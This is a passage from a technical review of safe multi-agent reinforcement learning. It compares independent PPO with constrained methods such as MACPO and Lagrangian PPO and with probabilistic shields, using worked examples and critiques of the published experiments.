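Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to language models that play strategic games. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, subtract three penalties from a model's payoff: one for being exploitable, one for harmful collusion and one for harm to outsiders. They trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple form of poker. Only one model learned at a time, against opponents that followed scripted strategies, so this isn't independent learning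 as in independent PPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, hostile opponents' advantage over Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.25. The paper claims an improvement over training on payoff alone, but its main tables compare the method only with the original models and with models trained on example games, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalties. In the poker game, training on examples alone had already made Gemma unexploitable by the scripted opponents. The printed algorithm also subtracts the same penalty from every attempt in a group and then subtracts the group's average, which cancels the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they avoid it by calculating exploitability separately for each attempt, but anyone who followed the printed steps would be training on payoff alone. A closer counterpart to the experiments above would train several language models at once, each on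 its own reward, which software such as OpenMLRL's independent PPO trainer could support.

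## Safety costs: independent PPO against constrained methods

Methods for social dilemmas mostly change rewards or how agents respond to them. Safety rules often concern events that the reward leaves out, such as a robot coming too close to a wall. Constrained methods record these events in a separate signal, the cost, and limit its expected total to a set budget. Independent PPO or MAPPO serves as a baseline that learns from the reward alone.

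### The constrained Markov game

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, add costs and budgets to a Markov game with a common reward R. At each step, agent i pays a cost Cᵢ that depends on the state and on its own action. The agents look for the joint policy π with the highest expected return

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

that also satisfies, for every agent i,

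Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the agent's budget. An agent can have several costs, each with its own budget. A joint policy that stays within every budget is feasible.

An agent's action does not directly affect the other agents' costs at that step, but it can raise their later costs by changing the state. A car that runs a red light may endanger nobody immediately, but the traffic it causes can lead to accidents among other cars. Each agent's expected cost therefore depends on all agents' policies.

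The budget limits the average cost per episode, so a policy with an expected cost of 25 could have no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast such budgets with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. The torque limit of a robot arm is an example, because exceeding it once can damage the hardware. If costs are never negative, only a budget of zero rules out all violations.

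### A cost outside the reward

Independent PPO computes its advantages from the one-step errors rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), and its critic learns V from rewards. The cost does not enter this calculation. Two actions with the same effect on reward therefore have the same true advantage, even if only one leads to a collision.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two routes while the other robots' policies stay fixed. The short route has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 40. The long route has an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 10. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, its expected reward is 8 + 2x and its expected cost is 10 + 30x.

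The short route's advantage is 10 − (8 + 2x) = 2 − 2x, which is positive until x reaches 1. Independent PPO therefore learns to take the short route every time, at a cost of 40. With a budget of 25, the best feasible policy takes each route half the time and earns 9.

Any safe behaviour that independent PPO learns is incidental. If near-collisions slowed the robot so much that the short route earned only 7, it would learn to take the long route and stay within budget. A small change in the delivery reward could reverse this, and nothing in the algorithm would correct it.

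### The Lagrangian version of PPO

A common way to add the budget is to put a price on cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, written μ here, and it is never negative. For one cost and one budget d, the objective that Kushwaha and colleagues derive is

L(π, μ) = J(π) − μ [J_C(π) − d]

where J_C is the expected total cost. For a fixed μ, the term μd doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − μc. Advantages add up in the same way as rewards. PPO can therefore train one critic for reward and another for cost, and replace its usual advantage with

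A = A_R − μA_C

The probability ratio and the clipping stay the same. After each batch, the multiplier changes according to

μ ← max[0, μ + η(J_C − d)]

where η is a step size. It rises while the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it.

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 0.65. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 previously had a combined advantage of 0.5, so PPO made it more likely. Its combined advantage is now 0.05. If the cost is still 40 after the next batch, the multiplier reaches 0.8, the combined advantage falls to −0.4, and PPO starts to make the action less likely.

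### Fixed penalties and oscillation

A simpler option is to keep μ fixed. In the warehouse example, the short route's penalised reward exceeds the long route's by 2 − 30μ. If μ is below 1/15, the robot always takes the short route and goes over the budget. If μ is above 1/15, it always takes the long route, which leaves 15 units of the budget unused and earns a reward of only 8. At exactly 1/15, both routes have the same penalised reward, so nothing leads the robot to mix them equally.

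A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to find a good weight by trial and error. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 for one of its baselines, and also a schedule that raised the weight during training.

An adjustable multiplier moves towards the right value automatically but may not settle there. Suppose the robot adapts fully between multiplier updates. At μ = 0 it takes the short route, the cost is 40, and μ rises to 0.15. Because this is above 1/15, the robot switches to the long route. The cost drops to 10, μ falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The cost averages exactly 25 over the cycle, but every second policy exceeds the budget by 15.

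Smaller policy updates make the cycle smoother but don't remove its cause. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above budget, so it is usually too high by the time the cost falls back within budget. Training the policy against the multiplier is in effect a zero-sum game, and the two can circle its solution as independent learners do in matching pennies.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write that such methods are prone to oscillation and constraint violations in practice. One remedy they cite adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller. The controller responds to the current violation and its rate of change as well as accumulated past violations, so the multiplier can start to fall as soon as the cost does.

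IP3O, the paper's own method, uses a penalty instead of a multiplier that accumulates. When the cost is above budget, the penalty grows in proportion to the overrun. Below the budget, it becomes a small bonus that soon levels off. With a penalty weight of 1 and the paper's setting of α = 0.5 for the size of the bonus, the warehouse robot would do best to take the short route about 45% of the time, with a cost of about 23.6 and a reward of 8.91. This policy is stable and within budget, but its reward is slightly below the optimum of 9. One of the paper's theorems nevertheless states that the penalised problem and the original one have the same solution.

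Violations early in training are hard to avoid with any of these multiplier methods. If the multiplier starts at zero, it rises only after the agents have exceeded the budget, so until then they learn as they would with reward-only PPO.

### MACPO step by step

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), one of two methods that Gu and colleagues introduced, checks each update against the budget before making it. The agents update one after another, as in HAPPO. In each iteration:

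1. The agents collect a batch of experience. A central critic provides the reward advantages, and a separate critic for each agent provides its cost advantages.
2. The algorithm draws a random order. For the next agent in that order, it estimates the gradient g of the team's reward, taking into account the updates already made, and the gradient b of the agent's own cost.
3. It looks for the parameter change Δ that increases reward most, g·Δ, under two conditions. The predicted cost must stay within budget, and the average KL divergence between the old and new policies must stay below a limit.
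4. These predictions are only local approximations, so the algorithm tries the step on the batch and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost is acceptable.
5. If no step satisfies the conditions, the agent ignores reward for this update and moves in the direction that lowers its cost.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the KL limit restricts Δ to a length of 1. Let g = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Without a cost constraint, the best step is (1, 0), which raises reward by 1 and cost by 0.6. The agent can take this step if its remaining cost budget is at least 0.6.

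If only 0.3 of the budget is left, the best step is about (0.94, −0.33), which uses it up and raises reward by 0.94. If nothing is left, the best step is (0.8, −0.6), which leaves the cost unchanged and raises reward by 0.8. If the agent is already 1.5 over budget, no step of length 1 can bring it back within the budget, so it takes the recovery step (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers its cost by 1 and its reward by 0.6.

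### MAPPO-Lagrangian

Step 3 needs the same kind of compute-heavy second-order calculation as TRPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the second method, keeps the sequential updates but replaces the constrained problem with the combined advantage A_R − μA_C and PPO's clipping. Each agent adjusts its policy and its multipliers in turn during several passes over the batch.

Despite its name, MAPPO-Lagrangian is closer to HAPPO than to MAPPO, because its agents have separate actors and update one at a time. HAPPO is therefore the better unconstrained method to compare it with.

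The printed algorithm also resets every multiplier to zero at the start of each agent's update, so the penalty on cost doesn't build up over training. With the reported settings, it would hardly build up within an update either. The multiplier's gradient contains the overrun times 1 − γ, which is 0.15 when the overrun is 15 and γ = 0.99. At the multiplier's learning rate of 0.001, even 200 gradient steps (five passes over 40 minibatches) would add only 0.03.

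The settings also list a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78. If this was the multiplier's starting value, the method may have behaved much like PPO with a fixed penalty of about 0.78. But the gradient has a second term, which sums cost advantages over the episode and could have moved the multiplier further.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure never lowers the team's return and never exceeds a budget. The proof depends on a bound for agent i's cost after all agents have updated:

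Jᵢ(new) ≤ Jᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + ν Σ Dₕ

Lᵢ is the predicted effect of agent i's own update on its cost. Dₕ is the largest KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies in any state, and the sum runs over all agents. The factor ν is the penalty weight from Kuba and colleagues' theorem on sequential updates, calculated from cost advantages instead of reward advantages.

Other agents' updates affect the bound on an agent's cost only through how far their policies move, so each agent can protect the others by taking a small enough step. It divides each other agent's remaining budget by ν and keeps its KL divergence below the smallest result. It also keeps the bound on its own cost within its own budget. Leaving its policy unchanged always satisfies both conditions, so the best permitted update never makes the team worse off.

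Like Kuba and colleagues' theorem, the proof requires exact advantages, now for cost as well as reward, and an exact best update for each agent. The safety theorem also states that every joint policy in the sequence is feasible, including the first. The pseudocode allows an unsafe first policy, and the experiments began with unsafe policies, so the theorem can't apply to those runs.

The permitted steps are also very small. If γ is 0.99 and the largest cost advantage is 1, ν is 39,600. An agent whose teammate has 1 unit of budget left could change its policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.000025. If the teammate had no budget left, any agent that updated before that teammate couldn't change its policy at all. MACPO's two sets of experiments used limits of 0.0065 and 0.001, about 260 and 40 times as large, and applied them to the average divergence instead of the maximum.

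MACPO with neural networks therefore doesn't inherit the guarantee. It estimates costs from a finite batch and treats them as linear in the parameters, so an update can look safe on the batch and still exceed the budget in later episodes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can produce infeasible policies, which is why MACPO needs its recovery step. MAPPO-Lagrangian has even less protection, because clipping enforces neither the budget nor a limit on the policy change.

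### Experiments with simulated robots

Gu and colleagues built two sets of tasks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, by adding hazards and costs to existing robot simulations. Each agent controls different joints of a single robot or of two robot arms, and all agents share one reward. The table lists the budgets that Gu and colleagues report for MACPO.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | Budget |
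|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso within 1.8 m of a wall, or robot toppled over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | The same | 1 |
| ManyAgent Ant, wider corridor with angled walls | The same | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Robot within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| TwoArmPegInHole | Peg in or too near a forbidden area | 30 |

The Ant budget is strict. If costs are discounted at 0.99 per step, one unsafe step in the first 160 steps of a 1,000-step episode is enough to exceed the budget, though other episodes without violations can bring the average back down.

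Independent PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, the unconstrained methods used for comparison, largely violated the constraints. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started with unsafe policies but soon brought their costs to about zero in the main experiments. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training. Gu and colleagues attribute this to its fixed five passes per update, which may be too few to solve the constrained problem.

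Neither constrained method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks more than unconstrained MAPPO. Both constrained methods often earned more than independent PPO. Gu and colleagues report rewards and costs only as learning curves over five seeds, so these rankings are more informative than any exact difference.

Costs near zero are well below some of the budgets, such as 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for TwoArmPegInHole. The agents may have missed reward they could have earned within the budget, or allowing higher costs may not have increased reward. Training with several budgets would show which.

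### What an unconstrained reference shows

An unconstrained learner estimates the reward available when safety is ignored. It also shows whether the constraint rules out the policies an agent would otherwise learn. Independent PPO exceeded the safety limit on the robot tasks, which shows that ordinary training does not produce safe behaviour there. If it had stayed within the limit, the tasks would have been a poor test of a constrained method.

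Independent PPO's reward is only a lower bound on the reward achievable without the constraint. When a constrained method earns more reward at a lower cost, independent PPO has failed to find a good policy, and its violations brought no extra reward. HAPPO scores higher, so comparing constrained methods with it gives a better estimate of how much reward is lost by satisfying the constraint on these tasks.

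Independent PPO's reward here may not be its best, because other settings may have worked better. All the PPO-based methods used a clip range of 0.2 and split each batch into 40 minibatches. On the StarCraft maps that Yu and colleagues selected, splitting each batch into just four had badly hurt MAPPO's results, though robot control is a different kind of task and the effect may not carry over.

The comparison also can't show that independent learning causes unsafe behaviour, because MAPPO and HAPPO have centralised critics and violated the constraints too. None of the three reference methods learned from the cost.

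None of the five methods that Gu and colleagues compared was a constrained version of independent PPO. Such a method would be easy to build by giving each agent its own Lagrange multiplier and a second critic that predicts cost from the agent's own observations. Comparing it with ordinary independent PPO would isolate the effect of the constraint, and comparing it with MAPPO-Lagrangian would show how much the central critic and sequential updates add.

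It would face a difficulty on these robots because every agent gets the same cost, whether or not its own joint caused the problem. The cost depends on where the torso ends up, which all the joints affect together.

### Costs that no single agent causes

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses this credit assignment problem. In its main example, three robots push a package around an obstacle. If the package hits the obstacle and each robot gets the same penalty, all three may learn to stop pushing, even though only one needed to push in a different direction.

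SafeDiSTL first measures how badly the team breaks a rule, such as keeping the package a minimum distance from obstacles. The cost of an episode is its worst violation. The method divides this cost among the steps where the violation reaches a new maximum, giving each the amount by which it raises the maximum. If the violations at five steps are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06, the step costs are 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0 and 0.01, which add up to 0.06.

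SafeDiSTL then divides each charge among the agents. It uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action would have altered the safety margin over the whole episode. If these sensitivities are 3, 1 and 0 for three agents at the step with a charge of 0.03, the agents' shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. SafeDiSTL multiplies each share by the charge and by the number of agents, so the agents' costs are 0.0675, 0.0225 and 0, and the average is still 0.03.

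Each agent learns from the common reward advantage minus the multiplier times its own cost advantage. The multiplier depends on the team's total cost, so dividing the cost among agents doesn't change the budget.

The shares reflect only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can be assigned as large a share as one that pushes equally hard towards it. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation and also note that preserving the total cost doesn't make the resulting policy gradient an unbiased estimate of the original one.

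The method was tested on package transport, on a navigation task in which four agents must stay within communication range, and on a traffic network with a limit on the number of vehicles in its centre. The unconstrained baseline was reward-only MAPPO, not independent PPO. The table gives mean percentages over six seeds. Transport results are for one obstacle, and traffic results are relative to MAPPO. "Equal split" uses the same running-maximum cost as SafeDiSTL but assigns it equally to all agents, and Adam is an optimiser that rescales the multiplier's steps.

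| Method | Transport: reached goal | Transport: kept rule | Transport: both | Navigation: both | Traffic: trips completed | Traffic: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, reward only | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 32.8 | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 78.6 | 0.5 |
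| Equal split with Adam | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 100.2 | 100.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

MAPPO kept the rule in only 10.4% of transport episodes and 0.9% of navigation episodes, which shows that the constraints bind. The constrained baselines were also weak in transport with one obstacle, where MAPPO reached the goal safely slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian did, and MACPO kept the rule no more often than MAPPO and never reached the goal.

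MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate actor for each agent, whereas MAPPO and SafeDiSTL used shared ones. Parameter sharing alone can make a large difference, so SafeDiSTL's lead over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian can't be attributed to dividing the cost alone. MAPPO-Lagrangian also reset its multipliers for each agent's update, which may have weakened its response to persistent violations.

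The equal-split versions are a better control because they also share an actor. In transport, the better of them reached the goal safely in 5.6% of episodes, against 35.6% for SafeDiSTL, so dividing the cost by influence helped there. In traffic, the plain equal split completed more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent almost as little time over the limit. SafeDiSTL's advantage over the older methods in that task therefore probably didn't come from how it divides the cost.

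The two equal-split versions also show how much the multiplier's update rule matters. In traffic, switching the update rule to Adam produced agents that behaved as if there were no constraint. This is probably because Adam largely removes the effect of the violation's size, so a huge overrun raises the multiplier only slightly faster than a small one.

SafeDiSTL is often unsafe in harder conditions. With three obstacles, it kept the safety rule in 17.4% of episodes and reached the goal safely in 3.5%. An equal split with Adam kept the rule in 70.8% but almost never reached the goal. Agents can keep the rule by hardly moving the package, so it is important to report safety and task success together.

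### Other recent comparisons

Guo, Zhao and colleagues took a different approach in tasks where agents must avoid obstacles and each other. A high-level policy based on MAPPO sets short-term targets, and a fixed controller adjusts each agent's movements to prevent collisions. The safety constraint applies at every step, with no allowance for violations. The method kept between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents safe in its six test environments. The safety guarantee assumes continuous time and complete information about neighbours, and the remaining violations occur because these assumptions do not fully hold.

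The baselines included MAPPO-Lagrangian and agents with fixed penalties, but no PPO agents trained on reward alone. The closest substitute was a hand-designed controller that steers straight towards the goal. In one environment it kept 32% of agents safe, which shows the task is dangerous. Because this controller doesn't learn, it can't show how much reward a trained but unconstrained team would have earned.

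Hazra and colleagues included unconstrained MAPPO when they tested IP3O on a driving simulator with several vehicles. They report that IP3O's total reward was comparable to the baselines', but they don't discuss its costs in this test. The simulator already lowers an agent's reward for crashing or leaving the road, so similar rewards could mean that MAPPO had also learned to avoid both. The result shows that IP3O's penalty did little harm to performance, but not that it made driving safer.

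### Ranking an ethical objective above reward

A lexicographic method puts objectives in strict order, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. It first finds the policies that do best on the most important objective, within some tolerance, and then chooses the one with the highest reward. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight or a numerical limit for the first objective.

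In the warehouse example, ranking low cost above reward with no tolerance would make the robot always take the long route, as would any fixed penalty above 1/15. A tolerance of 15 would allow any policy with a cost of up to 25, and the robot would again do best to take each route half the time. The tolerance acts as a budget measured from the lowest achievable cost.

Torquet Luna's bachelor's thesis, *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning* (2024), combined this idea with independent PPO. Each agent learns separately and uses Lagrange multipliers to protect the higher-ranked objective while it improves the lower-ranked one. In the test game, agents gather apples and can put some in a donation box. The ethical objective is for the more efficient gatherer to help the less efficient one survive.

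The lexicographic agents learned to help, but their policies were similar to those of independent PPO. This suggests that the PPO baseline also had the ethical objective in its reward, since agents rewarded only for their own apples would have no obvious reason to donate. If so, the comparison was between ranking the same objectives and weighting them, and a suitable weight was evidently enough in this small game. A strict ranking would be more useful where nobody knows a suitable weight in advance.

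## Independent PPO against shielded agents

A shield works on individual actions before the agent takes them, whereas a cost budget limits an average. Most shields block every action that counts as unsafe. Chatterji and Acar instead gave independent PPO agents probabilistic shields, which reweight actions by how safe they are, and compared these agents with unshielded ones in four games.

### Blocking and reweighting

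A blocking shield can be pre-posed, removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or post-posed, replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a pre-posed shield to PPO as a mask that marks each action as allowed or forbidden at every training step.

Both need a yes-or-no verdict on every action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the verdict with a probability. If P(safe | s, a) is the estimated probability that action a is safe in state s, the safety of a whole policy π is

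P_π(safe | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(safe | s, a)

and the shielded policy is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Suppose an agent chooses each of two actions half the time, and the actions are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The policy's safety is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. The shielded probabilities are 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, which raises the policy's safety to 0.675 + 0.075 = 0.75. A blocking shield with a cutoff of 0.5 would raise it to 0.9, but the agent would never try the second action. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the formula removes the unsafe actions and rescales the rest, as a blocking shield does.

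Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe. The gain in safety equals the variance of the safety probabilities divided by their mean, which is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 in the example. Chatterji and Acar extend the result to several agents, each with its own shield. They add that the joint policy becomes strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy violates its shield, but this also requires the safety probabilities to vary across at least one agent's actions. If both of an agent's actions are 30% safe, the variance is zero and reweighting does not change that agent's policy.

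The guarantee is also relative to the same policy without its shield, not to the policy that independent PPO would have learned on its own. If the riskier action in the example earns more reward, PPO can raise that action's base probability to 99%. Its shielded probability is then about 97%, and the agent acts safely only 32% of the time. That is slightly better than the base policy's 31%, as the theorem guarantees, but much worse than the 60% of an unshielded agent that picks at random. Chatterji and Acar state that their method does not guarantee safety at each step, only an improvement in expectation.

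### The safety term in the PPO loss

The shield changes PPO in two places. First, π⁺ replaces π in the probability ratio, because the recorded actions were sampled from π⁺. Yang and colleagues point out that shielded learners often sample from the shielded policy but update the unshielded one as if the actions had come from it, which can lead to a suboptimal policy. A mask also avoids this problem, as long as the ratio uses the masked probabilities.

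Second, the loss includes a penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s). This is 0 for a completely safe policy and about 0.29 for one that is 75% safe. With a weight α, the objective that the agent maximises becomes

L = L_clip − c_V L_V + c_H H + α log P_π⁺(safe | s)

with the last term averaged over the batch like the others. It gives the agent a reason not to cancel the shield by shifting its base policy towards a risky action that pays well. Yang and colleagues print a minus sign before this term in their combined gradient. Since the rest of that gradient points towards higher return, anyone who followed it literally would reward unsafe behaviour.

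In their single-agent experiments, the method caused about 50% fewer violations than PPO and 26% fewer than a blocking shield when all sensors were perfect. Its return was only 0.5% above PPO's. In a car-racing game, the blocking shield led to 18% more violations than plain PPO, because the shield's sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's momentum.

### Scores that follow from the shield

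Chatterji and Acar wrote their shields in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with probabilities, and set α to 1 in the multi-agent games. They report averages over five seeds, although the captions of their grid-world learning curves give the number as three. The table shows their stag hunt results, with the payoffs used earlier.

| Agents | Reward per step | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1.99 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
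| Cooperative shield | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed-equilibrium shield | 2.57 ± 0.48 | 0.58 |

The cooperative shield gives hare a safety probability of 0, which leaves only stag. π⁺ always chooses it, so both agents earn 5 from the first step, whatever their networks have learned.

The same is true in Centipede, where two players take turns to continue or stop while a pot grows by 2 per turn from a start of 1. A player that stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other player gets half minus 1. If neither stops, they split the final pot equally. An episode has up to 50 steps, and both players take a turn in each step. Players that always continue therefore split a pot of 1 + 100 × 2 = 201 and get 100.50 each.

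The shielded agents, whose shield forbids stopping, earned exactly that return. Independent PPO averaged 42.35 with a standard deviation of 36.62, because some pairs learned to play to the end while others stopped early. Chatterji and Acar also shielded independent Q-learners with two different exploration rules. Without shields, these scored 34.62 and 1.73 during training. With shields, both scored 100.50 in every run, as one would expect if learning played no part.

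"Safety" in this game is the probability of continuing. Stopping does no harm in the ordinary sense, so the rise from 0.83 to 1.00 measures compliance with the designer's rule. The paper's single-agent test, in which a cart had to balance a pole while staying near the centre of the screen, is closer to the usual meaning of safety. Plain PPO reached a safety score of about 0.88, while shielded PPO was almost perfectly safe within ten episodes but earned less reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in other single-agent tasks, where shielded PPO stayed safe throughout training but learned more slowly than PPO.

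A random policy behind the same shield would show how much of a score comes from the shield alone. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, ran such a control with blocking shields that prevent collisions. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two random agents both reached their targets in 27.3% of runs without a shield and in 92.9% with the better of two shields. In the stag hunt and Centipede, random agents behind the cooperative shields would score 5.00 and 100.50, so those two comparisons with independent PPO show the value of supplied knowledge rather than of a better learner.

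### The case for equilibrium selection

Chatterji and Acar present shielding as a way to select among equilibria. This is a reasonable aim in the stag hunt, because hunting the stag together is stable once the agents reach that equilibrium. A designer who knows which equilibrium is better could use a shield to guide the agents to it without changing their rewards.

The agents might not keep hunting stag without the shield. Under the cooperative shield, the shielded policy π⁺ chooses stag with probability 1 whatever the network parameters. The policy gradient and the safety term depend only on π⁺, so neither changes the actor. If the code follows the printed formulas, removing the shield would expose a nearly untrained policy that hunts stag about half the time, and the agents would drift to hare. Continuing training without shields would show whether the agents had learned to cooperate or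 the shield still determined every action.

The mixed-equilibrium shield, as described, should have no effect on a player's choices, although it seems to offer better evidence because it leaves both actions open. An action's safety probability falls as its share of the player's last 50 choices moves away from the target of 60% stag and 40% hare. With two actions, both shares are always off target by the same amount. A player that has hunted stag 80% of the time is 20 points too high on stag and 20 points too low on hare, so both actions have a safety probability of 0.8 and reweighting leaves the base policy unchanged. The safety term doesn't help either, since it depends only on past choices. Agents with this shield nevertheless hunted stag 58% of the time, so the code probably does something else, such as penalising only the overused action.

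Centipede is a borderline case of equilibrium selection. Normally the last player gains by stopping, so by backward induction the first player stops immediately. With the payoffs used here, playing to the end is an equilibrium only because the last player, facing a pot of 199, gets 100.50 whether it stops or continues.

### Public goods with a changing multiplier

The public goods game tests a shield that adjusts its strength. Two players each have 2 coins to keep or contribute to a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor fₜ. Each round, fₜ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the players see it before they choose. A player who contributes gets back fₜ coins from their own 2, so contributing benefits the contributor only if fₜ exceeds 2, but it raises welfare whenever fₜ exceeds 1.

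The shield estimates μ from past rounds. It treats refusing to contribute as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and treats contributing as unsafe otherwise. The shield is strongest when fₜ equals the estimated mean, in which case it rules out the disfavoured action completely. If fₜ is one standard deviation away, that action has a safety probability of about 0.68, so an agent that would otherwise choose each action half the time takes the favoured action 59% of the time.

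Independent PPO agents learned to respond to each round, refusing when fₜ was below 1 and contributing when it was above 2, while shielded agents followed the average multiplier, μ. Shielded agents cooperated more consistently, especially for μ between 1 and 2, and their rewards varied less. At μ = 0.5 they correctly learned to keep their coins but earned slightly less than the unshielded agents, because they did not contribute in the occasional round with a high multiplier. Otherwise their rewards matched or exceeded those of independent PPO.

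At μ = 1.5, this shield steers the agents away from the Nash equilibrium of the average game, although Chatterji and Acar describe it as guiding them to the expected Nash equilibrium. An agent gets back an average of 1.5 coins from its own contribution of 2, so keeping the coins is better whatever its partner does. If both contribute, each gets an average of 3 coins instead of 2. The shield therefore leads them to a better outcome, much as a common reward would. Independent PPO with a common reward would be a useful second baseline, because its agents would have an incentive to contribute in exactly the rounds where fₜ is above 1.

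### Weak and strong shields in the grid world

In the grid-world stag hunt, two agents move for 200 steps around a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each earns 10 if both step onto the stag at the same time. An agent that hunts it alone loses 2, and a plant is worth 2.

The strong shield has three rules. An agent away from the stag must move towards it, an agent beside it must wait until the other is also beside it, and then both must hunt. The weak shield has only the last rule and leaves all other behaviour to learning.

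| Agents | Plants | Successful hunts | Lone hunts | Return in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 18.74 | 0.09 | 5.50 | 13.71 ± 4.97 |
| Weak shield | 18.73 | 12.80 | 14.25 | 68.48 ± 35.19 |
| Strong shield | 11.33 | 77.32 | 11.07 | 386.86 ± 46.50 |

The columns are consistent if the return is an average per agent and each successful hunt counts once for each hunter. With the weak shield, for example, (18.73 × 2 + 12.80 × 10 − 14.25 × 2)/2 = 68.48. On this reading, the strong shield led to about 39 joint hunts per episode.

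The strong shield's rules amount to a nearly complete hunting policy, leaving the agents little to learn except which of two suitable directions to take. Its score is therefore weak evidence of learning, as was the 5.00 in the one-step game. The weak shield's result supports Chatterji and Acar better, because its agents chose for themselves when to approach the stag and whether to wait there. Rules for what to do once both were beside it were enough to raise the return fivefold. The large standard deviation suggests that some runs benefited much more than others. Testing a random policy behind the weak shield would show how many of the hunts came from chance meetings.

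Lone hunts, the closest thing to an accident in this game, more than doubled with the weak shield and doubled with the strong one, even though the mean safety scores were 0.96 and 0.95. A designer who wanted to prevent lone hunts would have preferred unshielded independent PPO.

### Partial shielding and shared networks

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some of the agents in five-player games. They compared separate networks, a shared critic, and full sharing of both actor and critic. In the public goods game, the shielded agents always contributed. Cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, and was at least as high with full sharing as with the other arrangements. Even at μ = 0.5, where each contributed coin returns only half a coin to the group, full sharing led unshielded agents to contribute more and the group to earn less.

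Part of the rise in cooperation is automatic, since three of the five agents are forced to contribute, which guarantees a rate of at least 60%. Comparing the weight-sharing arrangements is more informative because the groups have the same number of shielded agents. The difference between them suggests that sharing weights led the unshielded agents to adopt the shielded behaviour.

Chatterji and Acar write that agents with a deterministic shield still receive a learning signal, but the printed formulas don't explain how, since a shield that leaves only one action gives the actor no gradient. The code may instead calculate the safety term from the base policy π. That term would be log π(contribute), which directly trains the shared network to contribute, with or without a shield at the output. Agents trained this way might also keep cooperating after a designer removed their shields.

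In the grid world, successful hunts rose with the number of strongly shielded agents. With two shielded agents out of five, full sharing already gave clearly more hunts than the other arrangements. Again, some of the rise is automatic, because two shielded agents can hunt together whatever the other three do. Counting the unshielded agents' hunts separately would show how far the behaviour had spread to them.

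Among groups of two to five unshielded agents, those with a fully shared actor and critic did worst, with minimal rewards and safety scores near zero. Agents that share a network all learn the same policy, and without shields they didn't learn to hunt together.

### Decentralised blocking shields

A shield that must prevent every violation has to consider what the other agents might do at the same moment. Suppose two robots face a one-lane bridge and each can wait or enter. Only entering together is unsafe. A central shield can allow all three of the other joint actions, but separate shields can't, because if each robot may enter, both may enter at once.

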